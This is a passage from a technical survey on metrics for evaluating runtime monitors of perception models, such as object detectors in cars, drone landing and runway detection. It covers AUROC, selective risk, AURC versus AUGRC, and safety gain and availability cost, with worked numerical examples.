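With λ = 10, the engineers count one miss as 10 false detections, so the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. Keeping a box with a 20% probability adds 0.8 false detections on average, while dropping it adds 0.2 misses, which count as 2 false detections. The model was trained on 21,831 driving images and needs no weather label when the car is driving.

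This setting does not limit the miss rate. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a limit by using conformal risk control to choose λ for each type of weather, and to use that value whenever it is more cautious than the engineers' own choice. This would again require calibration images for each type of weather and a way to recognise which type is present. The estimated probabilities also shift with the weather. In the fog images from DAWN, about 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off contained real objects, so the system would discard some boxes that it should keep.

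## Which metric answers which question

Researchers compare monitors with a few standard metrics, mostly AUROC and the false-positive rate. AUROC depends on which frames count as positives, so a score of 0.90 in a paper on unfamiliar images can measure something different from a 0.90 in a paper on missed pedestrians.

### One ranking, two labels

Suppose a monitor gives alarm scores to ten frames from a car's camera. The table lists the frames from highest score to lowest.

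| Rank | Frame | Unfamiliar? | Did the detector miss someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light snow | Yes | No |
| 2 | Pedestrian in a long hooded coat | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Tunnel with orange lamps | Yes | No |
| 4 | Pedestrian between parked cars | No | Yes |
| 5 | Street full of roadworks | Yes | No |
| 6 | Sunny crossing | No | No |
| 7 | Crowded bus stop | No | Yes |
| 8 | Row of parked vans | No | No |
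| 9 | Cyclist far down the road | No | Yes |
| 10 | Empty side street | No | No |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one positive and one negative frame, in which the positive frame has the higher score. It can be counted by hand for a small set. If the four unfamiliar frames are the positives and the other six are the negatives, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The monitor ranks 23 of them correctly and is wrong only in scoring the parked cars above the roadworks, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

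If the four error frames are the positives, there are again 24 pairs, but the monitor ranks only 12 of them correctly. Its AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance. A paper on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could therefore report this monitor as excellent, while one on failure prediction could report it as useless.

A perfect failure predictor can also do poorly at detecting unfamiliar frames. It would give the four error frames a score of 1 and the rest 0. Its AUROC would be 1 for errors but 0.375 for unfamiliar frames, counting each tie as half a success. That is worse than chance, because three of the four error frames are familiar.

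### Three meanings of "false-positive rate"

The false-positive rate is even easier to misread, because papers also differ in which quantity they hold fixed.

| Kind of paper | What it holds fixed | What it calls the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | The monitor accepts 95% of familiar images | The share of unfamiliar images that it accepts |
| *TRIM* | The monitor flags 95% of error frames | The share of error-free frames that it flags |
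| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) | The monitor flags 5% of error-free images | That same 5% |

In OOD papers, a false positive is an unfamiliar image that raises no alarm, but in the other two kinds of paper it is a needless alarm. The false positive rate in those papers is therefore the monitor's false-alarm rate.

In the ten frames, a monitor that must accept all six familiar frames also has to accept the roadworks, one of the four unfamiliar frames, so its OOD false-positive rate is 25%. To flag all four error frames, it has to flag everything down to the distant cyclist, including five of the six error-free frames, which gives a false-alarm rate of 83%.

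### From a false-alarm rate to a number of alarms

Even with the right label, the AUROC does not show how many alarms a car would get, because it ignores how common errors are. TRIM, the lidar monitor that reads several frames in a row, had an AUROC of 0.704 on a test set where 918 of the 6,019 frames (15.25%) were error frames. To catch 95% of the error frames, it had to flag 75.9% of the other 5,101 frames.

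That makes 872 correct alarms and 3,872 false ones. The monitor raises an alarm on 79% of frames, and only 18% of those alarms are correct. An alarm on every frame would be correct 15% of the time, so TRIM's alarm adds little information at this setting. These recordings have two labelled frames per second, so the monitor would raise about 95 alarms a minute.

Yatbaz and colleagues also measured the false-alarm rate at lower targets. The last three columns follow from their figures and the number of error frames.

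| Error frames caught | Error-free frames flagged | Share of all frames flagged | Alarms that are right | Error frames among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 22.3% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 78.8% | 18.4% | 3.6% |

At a target of 99%, every version they tested flagged at least 91.9% of the error-free frames.

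The share of correct alarms depends on the error rate π, the share of error frames caught r, and the false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are right = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

If only 1% of the frames were error frames, about 1.2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct at the same threshold, although its AUROC and false-alarm rate would not change. For half of its alarms to be correct while it catches 95% of the errors, TRIM would need a false-alarm rate of 17% on its own test set, and just under 1% on a set with 1% error frames. A detector that makes fewer errors therefore needs a monitor with a much lower false-alarm rate to keep the same share of alarms correct.

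The AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use for safety. When Yatbaz and colleagues gave a version of TRIM four frames instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.692, but its false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed almost the same, at 82.6% and 82.7%. In the version with the best AUROC, which uses only two backbone blocks, the extra frames lowered the false-alarm rate from 81.8% to 75.9%. An engineer who needs to catch nearly every error should compare monitors by their false-alarm rates at 95% recall.

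### Selective risk and coverage

A planner that receives a frame without an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the frame contains an error. Two quantities describe this:

coverage = accepted frames / all frames

selective risk = accepted error frames / accepted frames

When TRIM catches 95% of the error frames, its selective risk is 3.6%, compared with an error rate of 15.25% without a monitor. But this lower risk applies only to the 21% of frames that TRIM accepts (its coverage).

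The same caution applies to detection recall among accepted images, which is the share of people in those images that the detector finds. Suppose a detector finds 1,400 of the 2,000 people in 1,000 images, and two monitors each accept some of the images and reject the rest.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 800 | 200 |
| People in the accepted images | 1,400 | 350 |
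| People found there | 1,260 | 315 |
| Recall among accepted images | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage | 80% | 20% |
| People missed without an alarm | 140 | 35 |

Recall among accepted images is informative only together with coverage. Both gates raise it from 70% to 90%, so recall alone doesn't distinguish them. The strict gate leaves fewer silent misses, but it raises an alarm on four images out of five. A gate could reach 100% recall by accepting a single image of one clearly visible person.

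KGFP raised this recall from 64.3% to 84.5% on the COCO test images, but the images it rejected contained at least 24% of the people. The people found in accepted images can't outnumber all the people found, so the accepted images contain at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of the people. The rejected share is probably higher than 24%, because the detector must have found some people in the rejected images too. The 5% false-alarm rate doesn't measure this loss, because it covers only images without a miss.

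Engineers can also fix the risk and compare the coverage each score achieves. Gogulapati (2026) did this in *ShiftGuard* with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One score was entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. Another was the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. A third combined entropy, the highest softmax probability and that distance.

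Gogulapati chose each threshold on labelled calibration images. For each candidate threshold, a statistical bound gave the highest plausible error rate among accepted images, and only thresholds with a bound below the target qualified. With a probability of at least 95%, the bounds hold simultaneously for all 315 tested combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size, which makes them conservative. With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, the entropy score accepted 84.8% of the 10,000 test images, with an error rate of 2.05% among those accepted.

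By these figures, the rule accepted about 174 of the classifier's 708 errors and rejected the other 534 or so. It also rejected about 980 correct answers. The combined score accepted only 80.6% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.21% of those. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on either the distance or the combined score qualified for the 5% target.

Entropy also had a higher AUROC for errors than distance, 0.923 against 0.822. The test used one dataset, one training run and a very simple distance, so it provides little evidence about better distance methods or about unfamiliar images.

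### The area under the risk-coverage curve

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot selective risk against coverage. The curve starts with the most trusted frame, which has the lowest alarm score, and adds the others in order of increasing score. Here is the curve for the ten frames above.

| Frames accepted | Error frames among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
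| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, here 0.37, and lower is better. Unlike the AUROC, it also improves when the detector makes fewer errors.

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC as the main metric for failure detection. At that time, four research fields (misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation) were working on the problem, each with its own tests. Their metrics often excluded methods from the other fields by design. For example, some could score only methods that output probabilities, which ruled out methods based on distances between features.

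Some methods change the classifier, which changes the set of errors that the monitor has to recognise. A method can therefore raise the AUROC for errors by making the classifier worse, if the errors it adds are easy to spot.

Jaeger and colleagues found such a case with ConfidNet, a network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC for errors than a dropout method, which runs the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the results. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. The AURC on CIFAR-100 was 0.067 for dropout and 0.073 for ConfidNet, so the dropout system accepted fewer errors on average.

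When Jaeger and colleagues evaluated all the methods in the same way, the plain softmax score performed best overall. The OOD methods did best on new classes from a very different setting, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Earlier comparisons had often put the softmax score at a disadvantage because computers usually store it as a 32-bit number, which rounds the highest values to 1 and erases their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, storing the score in 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

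Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) reached a similar result with a different metric in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. They tested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat the softmax score at recognising errors, although several had done well at recognising unfamiliar images or at calibration, meaning that a network's answers are right as often as its confidence implies.

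Bernhardt and colleagues showed with a simulation that calibration and error detection are separate. Two models made the same predictions and ranked them in the same order, but one was overconfident. Its calibration error was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the other, yet both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

They avoided risk-coverage curves because the curves mix the quality of the confidence score with the accuracy of the classifier. A group of networks that vote together usually classifies better than a single network, so it gets a lower curve even if its confidence is no better at picking out errors. Jaeger and colleagues regarded the same mixing as an advantage. It is a drawback for a researcher improving a monitor for a fixed detector, who wants to know how well the monitor ranks errors, but it suits an engineer choosing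 a whole system, who wants to know how many errors will get through.

### Why confident errors dominate the AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues found a flaw in the AURC (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). Several of them had worked on the 2022 study that recommended the metric.

Suppose a detector makes one error in ten frames, on the frame the monitor trusts most. The selective risk is then 1/1 when the monitor accepts one frame, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on to 1/10. These ten values average 0.293. If the error is instead on the least trusted frame, the selective risk is zero until the monitor accepts all ten frames, and the average is 0.01. An error on the most trusted frame therefore raises the average about 29 times as much as one on the least trusted frame, and this ratio grows with the size of the test set.

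As a result, a system can be worse in every respect and still get a better AURC. Here are two invented systems, each tested on ten frames.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error frames | 2 | 3 |
| Their places in the order of trust | 1st and 10th | 4th, 5th and 6th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |

System B makes more errors and ranks them worse, but the AURC favours it because system A's most trusted frame is an error.

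On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a more accurate classifier and ranked errors better than another, but had a worse AURC. A few confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this, and their images were ambiguous or mislabeled. Label problems matter in object detection too, because annotators often overlook objects. If a detector finds a real bicycle that the annotators missed, a rule that counts false detections marks the frame as an error, and trusting that frame may make the monitor's AURC much worse.

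Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the exact weight of each error for very large test sets. If a monitor trusts a frame more than it trusts a fraction G of the others, an error on that frame has weight −ln(1 − G). The weights average 1 over all frames but have no upper limit.

### The corrected area

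Traub and colleagues trace the flaw to what the AURC averages. Selective risk is a good measure at one chosen threshold, because it gives the chance that an accepted frame contains an error. But it leaves out the rejected frames, so when coverage is low, each error counts as a large share of very few frames. They replace it with the generalised risk:

generalised risk = accepted error frames / all frames

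Generalized risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. It is the chance that a frame will be a silent error, estimated before the monitor judges it. The area under its curve is the AUGRC. Lower is again better, and the AUGRC cannot exceed 0.5.

With this change, an error's weight grows in proportion to its place in the ranking.

| Share of other frames that the monitor trusts less | Weight of an error in the AURC | Weight of an error in the AUGRC |
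|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The AUGRC can also be calculated from the accuracy and the AUROC for errors. Averaging over all coverage levels is the same as picking a frame at random and setting the threshold at its score. The AUGRC is therefore the probability that, of two frames picked at random, the first contains an error and the monitor rates it at least as reliable as the second.

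Let a be the accuracy, here the share of frames without an error. Two cases contribute:

1. Both frames contain errors. This has a probability of (1 − a)², and in half of these cases the monitor trusts the first frame more. The contribution is ½(1 − a)².
2. The first frame contains an error and the second does not. This has a probability of a(1 − a). The monitor wrongly trusts the first frame more with a probability of 1 − AUROC. The contribution is (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a).

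Adding them gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the monitor that ranked the ten street frames, the accuracy is 0.6 and the AUROC for errors is 0.5, so the AUGRC is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.20. The AUGRC is 0.10 for system A and 0.165 for system B. Lower is better, so it correctly ranks A ahead of B.

The second term remains even with a perfect ranking, because at high coverage the monitor has to accept some errors. Subtracting it leaves a measure of the ranking alone. Bernhardt and colleagues were concerned about curves that mix two qualities. Reporting the accuracy and the AUROC alongside the AUGRC addresses much of that concern, because it shows how much each contributes.

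On TRIM's test set, the accuracy is 84.75% and the AUROC is 0.704, so the AUGRC is 0.296 × 0.8475 × 0.1525 + ½ × 0.1525², or about 0.050. This means that, averaged over all thresholds, about 5.0% of all frames are error frames that the monitor accepts. The same formula gives the AUGRC for the other monitors in that experiment.

| Monitor | AUROC for errors | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 1 | 1.2% |
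| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 5.0% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 5.2% |
| Distance to error-free training frames | 0.617 | 6.1% |
| Random scores | 0.5 | 7.6% |
| Detector's highest score, reversed | 0.436 | 8.5% |

The formula also shows when improving the detector would help more than improving the monitor. If the detector had half as many error frames and the AUROC stayed at 0.704, the AUGRC would fall to 2.4%. To reach 2.4% with the present detector, the monitor's AUROC would have to rise to 0.91. But the AUROC might not stay the same, since the errors that remain in a better detector may be harder to recognise.

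Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The two metrics put different scores in the top three on five of the datasets. Each metric's ranking was stable when they resampled the test images, so chance does not explain the differences.

The AUGRC averages over every threshold, including those where a monitor accepts nearly everything. Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the curve when some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant. For a monitor that has to catch 95% of errors, the false-alarm rate at that recall is more useful than the AUGRC.

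The AURC's heavy penalty for very confident errors is defensible, because no practical threshold would catch them. The AUGRC also gives confident errors the most weight, but a few mislabelled frames don't determine its result.

### When errors have different costs

The AURC, and the AUGRC with a plain error label, treat all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a proof that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC, even if one makes more serious errors. The same limitation applies to any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong answers. The proof also shows that the AURC and a metric that accounts for severity can rank two systems in opposite orders.

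For example, two monitors might each accept 100 frames with one error and have identical curves, even though the detector missed a parked car 60 metres away in one case and a child on the crossing in the other. One remedy is to narrow the error label, as TRIM does by counting only objects in a corridor ahead of the car. Another is to replace the 0 or 1 for each frame with a score for how serious the error is. The generalised risk allows this because Traub and colleagues define it for any measure of error. With such scores, the AUROC formula no longer applies, so the area has to be calculated from the curve itself.

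### Scoring unfamiliar and misclassified images together

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) proposed a single test for both tasks. They argue that a classifier in use receives familiar and unfamiliar images together, and that one score can't handle both tasks well. Their system uses an OOD score to decide whether an image is familiar and the softmax score to decide whether to trust the answer, and it accepts the image only if both scores pass their thresholds.

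The double-scoring (DS) metrics extend two existing metrics to this setting. For DS-F1, precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The F1 score combines the two, and DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

DS-AURC is the average selective risk, with coverage measured on familiar images only. Every unfamiliar image that the system accepts counts as an error. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

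Li, Sha and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B transformer trained on ImageNet. "Near" sets contain new classes that look like known ones, and "far" sets contain very different images. The first row of the table gives the ordinary AURC of the softmax score, and the other rows give DS-AURC. Values can't be compared across columns because the share of unfamiliar images differs between the test sets.

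| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis distance | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Softmax and nearest neighbour | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| Softmax and ViM | 19.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 8.2% |

The second score helped most with very different images, reducing the average risk on ImageNet's far set by about a fifth. On near sets, it reduced the original risk by at most 3% for CIFAR-100 and 6% for ImageNet.

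The best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the softmax score alone, because an OOD threshold that accepts everything reduces the system to that score. Computing the metrics also involves choosing the best thresholds using the test images, which an engineer could not do.

A stricter experiment set the thresholds beforehand, using separate familiar images from CIFAR-100 and unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10. On a test set that included handwritten digits as unfamiliar images, the F1 score was 24.4% with the softmax score alone, 24.9% with an OOD score alone, and 26.0% with both. Using both scores was still best, but choosing the best thresholds on the test set would have given 31.9%, so moving the thresholds to new data lowered F1 by more than adding a second score raised it.

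On the CIFAR-100 near sets, better training helped more than a second score did. SURE+, a combination of training techniques from Li, Sha and colleagues, reduced the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3% with the softmax score used for both purposes. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which lowers the risk even if the confidence scores rank errors no better. On ImageNet's near sets, with a larger transformer, the second score helped more. Adding the OOD method ReAct as the second score reduced the risk from 16.8% to 14.6%, while SURE+ with the softmax score alone gave 15.6%.

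The joint metrics have two drawbacks for object detection. DS-AURC averages selective risk, so it also gives confident errors too much weight. And it counts every accepted unfamiliar image as a failure, which is right for a classifier that has no correct label to give. But the object detector in the ten-frame example found everyone in the unfamiliar snow, tunnel and roadworks frames. A monitor would be right to accept those frames, yet the joint metrics would penalise it for each one. For silent misses, it makes more sense to include unfamiliar frames in the test set and label every frame by whether the detector missed someone.

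### Choosing a metric

| Question | Metric | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor recognise frames unlike the training data? | AUROC with unfamiliar frames as positives, or the share of unfamiliar frames accepted when it accepts 95% of familiar ones | Which datasets count as unfamiliar |
| Does it rank error frames above the others? | AUROC with error frames as positives | The rule for an error frame |
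| How many needless alarms does it take to catch nearly all errors? | False-alarm rate at a fixed recall, such as 95% | The share of error frames in the test set |
| How often is an alarm right? | Precision of the alarms | The share of error frames expected on the road |
| How likely is an error in a frame that the monitor accepts? | Selective risk at the chosen threshold | Coverage |
| How many people does the detector find in accepted frames? | Recall among accepted frames | Coverage |
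| Which combination of detector and monitor lets the fewest errors through, over all thresholds? | AUGRC | Accuracy and AUROC for errors |
| Which system makes the least costly errors? | Generalised risk with a cost for each error | How the costs were set |
| Does an estimated 10% chance of a miss mean a miss in one frame out of ten? | Calibration error or Brier score | AUROC for errors |
| Does a classifier accept only familiar images that it gets right? | DS-F1 or DS-AURC | The share of unfamiliar images in the test set |

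## What a monitor does for the whole system

The scores so far depend on how many errors a monitor catches. Whether the monitor makes a car safer also depends on what those errors would have led to and how the car responds to the alarm. Failing to detect a person usually has no consequence if they are on the pavement, but it can be fatal if they are in the road.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows that a detector can miss things far more often than the car crashes. Its safety calculation assumes a car that drives at 40 km/h, records ten frames a second and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. The detector misses something in about 23% of frames, and the calculation assumes that every missed stopped vehicle leads to a crash. This gives about one crash every 2,000 frames, or every three minutes. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because the paper's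 tracker drops a vehicle only after nine missed frames and so easily bridges a miss that lasts one frame.

False alarms can also cause accidents. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the safety requirements for a network that recognises stop signs. A car that stops for a sign that isn't there is more likely to be hit from behind, and other drivers may overtake suddenly because its behaviour is unpredictable. The requirements therefore limit false detections as well as misses.

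### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take these consequences into account. Each moment of a drive gets a mission score, which is high when the vehicle is making progress, and a safety score, which is low when, for example, the vehicle hits someone. Adding up each score from the current frame to the end of the drive gives a mission return M and a safety return S.

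Let f be the detector on its own, f+m the detector with a monitor, and f* a detector that is always right. Averaged over all inputs in the operational design domain (ODD), the measures are

safety gain = average of S(f+m) − S(f)

residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f+m)

availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f+m)

Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the progress lost to alarms. Safety gain is negative if the monitor causes more danger than it removes. Adding safety gain and residual hazard cancels S(f+m) and leaves the average of S(f*) − S(f), the hazard of the detector without a monitor. This total doesn't depend on the monitor, so it must be the same for any two monitors tested on the same detector and frames.

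Nobody can compute the whole future of a drive from one frame, so engineers approximate the returns on a labelled test set. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, Guerin and colleagues use

S = 0 if the output is wrong and the monitor accepts it, otherwise 1

M = 0 if the output is right and the monitor rejects it, otherwise 1

Here is an invented test with 1,000 frames.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
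|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Detector right | 90 | 810 |

The safety gain is 60/1,000, or 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04, and the availability cost is 0.09. The first two sum to the detector's error rate, 0.10. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the share of errors caught, 60%. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct frames gives the false-alarm rate, 10%. With these simple returns, the three measures contain the same information as the usual ones. Both sets assume that all errors are equally dangerous, that an alarm removes the danger completely, and that a false alarm only wastes time.

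### Changing the assumed costs

Suppose the missed person is in the road in ten of the 100 error frames and on the pavement in the other 90. Monitors A and B both have the confusion table above, but they catch different errors. The safety gains below are per 1,000 frames.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the road: misses caught (of 10) | 9 | 3 |
| People on the pavement: misses caught (of 90) | 51 | 57 |
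| Safety gain if all misses count as 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety gain if a miss on the pavement counts as 0.05 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Safety gain if each alarm also adds a danger of 0.05 | 4.1 | −1.7 |

If all misses count equally, the monitors are equally good. If misses on the pavement count for less, A is twice as good as B. The last row assumes that every alarm makes the car brake hard, which adds some danger of a rear-end collision. The 150 alarms then add 7.5 to the total danger, and B makes the car less safe than having no monitor. An alarm is worth raising only if it removes more danger, on average, than the braking adds.

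The generalised risk from the previous section can weight accepted errors by severity, but it has no term for harm caused by an alarm. Guerin and colleagues make the same criticism of selective risk and coverage.

### A simulated street and a drone landing

Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to test how much the choice of returns matters. A car with a YOLOv5 detector drives down a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An emergency braking system stops the car when a detected pedestrian's box overlaps a zone ahead of the car. The monitor raises an alarm, which also stops the car, if the image has too little contrast or if boxes appear suddenly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, with up to 220 frames each, while adding faults such as smoke, glare, rain and noise to the images.

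The monitor was first scored on whether each alarm matched a detector error. The same runs were then scored by outcome, with a penalty for hitting the pedestrian and a mission score of 1 for every frame in which the car was moving.

| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

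The monitor catches three quarters of the errors with little downside by the first measure. By the second, it prevents half of the collisions but reduces driving time by 80%. The collision figures are rough because they correspond to only about eight runs with an accident, four of which the monitor prevented.

The availability cost rises so much because one false alarm ends the run. If a monitor had a 6.5% chance of a false alarm in each frame, independent of other frames, it would stop about half of all cars within ten frames. Some assumptions favour the monitor, because the simulated car stops instantly and nothing hits it from behind, but a real car could set off again after a needless stop.

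In the second example, a drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the drone looks for circular areas with no road or building in them. The monitor examines each candidate area again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building pixel. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues left out the availability cost because progress doesn't matter in an emergency.

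The monitor was tested on 420 aerial images, some with added fog, blur or other faults. When scored only on whether it rejected unsafe areas, it had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. These add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe candidates. When scored on the safety of the place where the drone would land, it had a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212, so it removed only about a third of the danger. Rejecting a safe area can force the drone to drop by parachute onto a worse one, and in some images the monitor's gain was negative.

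### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues, whose landing system was discussed earlier, used the same three measures to compare an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and a model-scope monitor on one detector. The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, draws a box around the runway in an image taken during the approach. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing images outside the ODD. The clean test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each.

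Each monitor uses different information:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees.
- The OOD monitor computes four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
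- The model-scope monitor works like Outside-the-Box. It reads the detector's last layer and is fitted only to correct detections from training.

The first two monitors run before the detector and the third runs after it. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports a false one. A match requires an IoU of at least 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the clean images. Its reported recall of 78.1% would imply an error rate of at least 21.9%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

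The last two columns below follow from the published measures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 21% |
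| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 27% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 24% |

Each monitor alone catches about a fifth of the errors, but the model-scope monitor does so with less than half the needless alarms. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since each one added to the sequence catches errors that the others miss. Together, the three catch about half.

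Together, the three monitors catch 48% of the detector's errors, but they also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the improvement is modest. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accept, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Most of that reduction comes from the model-scope monitor, which alone lowers the error rate among accepted images to 18.1%. Alarms from the ODD and OOD monitors are right about as often as alarms on random images would be.

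This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor because the availability cost counts some rejections as losses even though they follow the rules. The system is not designed to work from outside the limits, so rejecting an image taken there is correct under the rules even when the detector finds the runway.

#### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. This did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table gives averages over the three levels.

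| Corruption | Error rate | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | Model scope: safety gain | Model scope: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| Defocus blur | 0.428 | 0.370 | 0.410 | 0.093 | 0.117 |
| Fog | 0.265 | 0.190 | 0.521 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| Frosted blur | 0.355 | 0.132 | 0.237 | 0.065 | 0.101 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.421 | 0.041 | 0.115 |
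| Average | 0.414 | 0.340 | 0.418 | 0.079 | 0.102 |

The OOD monitor caught 82% of the errors on corrupted images, and the model-scope monitor caught 19%. Together they caught 85%, with an availability cost of 0.44. Heavy noise degraded both the detector and the model-scope monitor, which uses the detector's values. At the strongest noise level, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the model-scope monitor flagged only 13%.

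The OOD monitor therefore did better here than one would expect from the argument against OOD detection, which is that many errors occur on familiar images and many unfamiliar images cause no error. The results on clean images fit the first half of that argument, since the monitor caught hardly more errors there than chance. On the corrupted images, the detector failed so often that rejecting nearly everything was a good way to catch errors. The monitor rejected every image in five of the 15 conditions.

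On average, the OOD monitor also needlessly rejected 42% of the corrupted images. In fog, the detector still worked on about three quarters of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected most of those. Its alarms in fog were correct 27% of the time, almost exactly the detector's error rate, so the monitor detected the fog but did not identify which foggy images the detector would get wrong.

Dario and colleagues accept this drawback because such corruptions are rare. Their ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, so foggy images are outside it. The ODD monitor missed them only because the dataset has no weather records, and an aircraft with a visibility sensor could apply the rule directly. If 5% of images were corrupted and the rest clean, the OOD monitor would catch about 26% of all errors.

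All three monitors are simple examples of their categories, and more refined ones may do better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they reached is not yet high enough for safety-critical use.

### A monitor made of readable rules

The fuzzy-rule monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* consists of rules that a person can read, whereas an alarm from a neural network doesn't explain what is wrong. The monitor's only inputs are the weather, type of road, time of day, and measures of the image such as brightness and contrast. It uses labelled examples to form groups of similar conditions, each represented by one typical image. The rules then classify the detector as reliable or unreliable in each group of conditions. They are "fuzzy" because a frame can belong to a group to varying degrees.

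Training on 6,127 frames from BDD100K produced ten groups, and the detector, a large YOLOv5, was unreliable in two of them. One group showed very dark city streets on clear nights. Engineers can describe these conditions in plain language when excluding them from the ODD, an advantage over a monitor that gives only a score.

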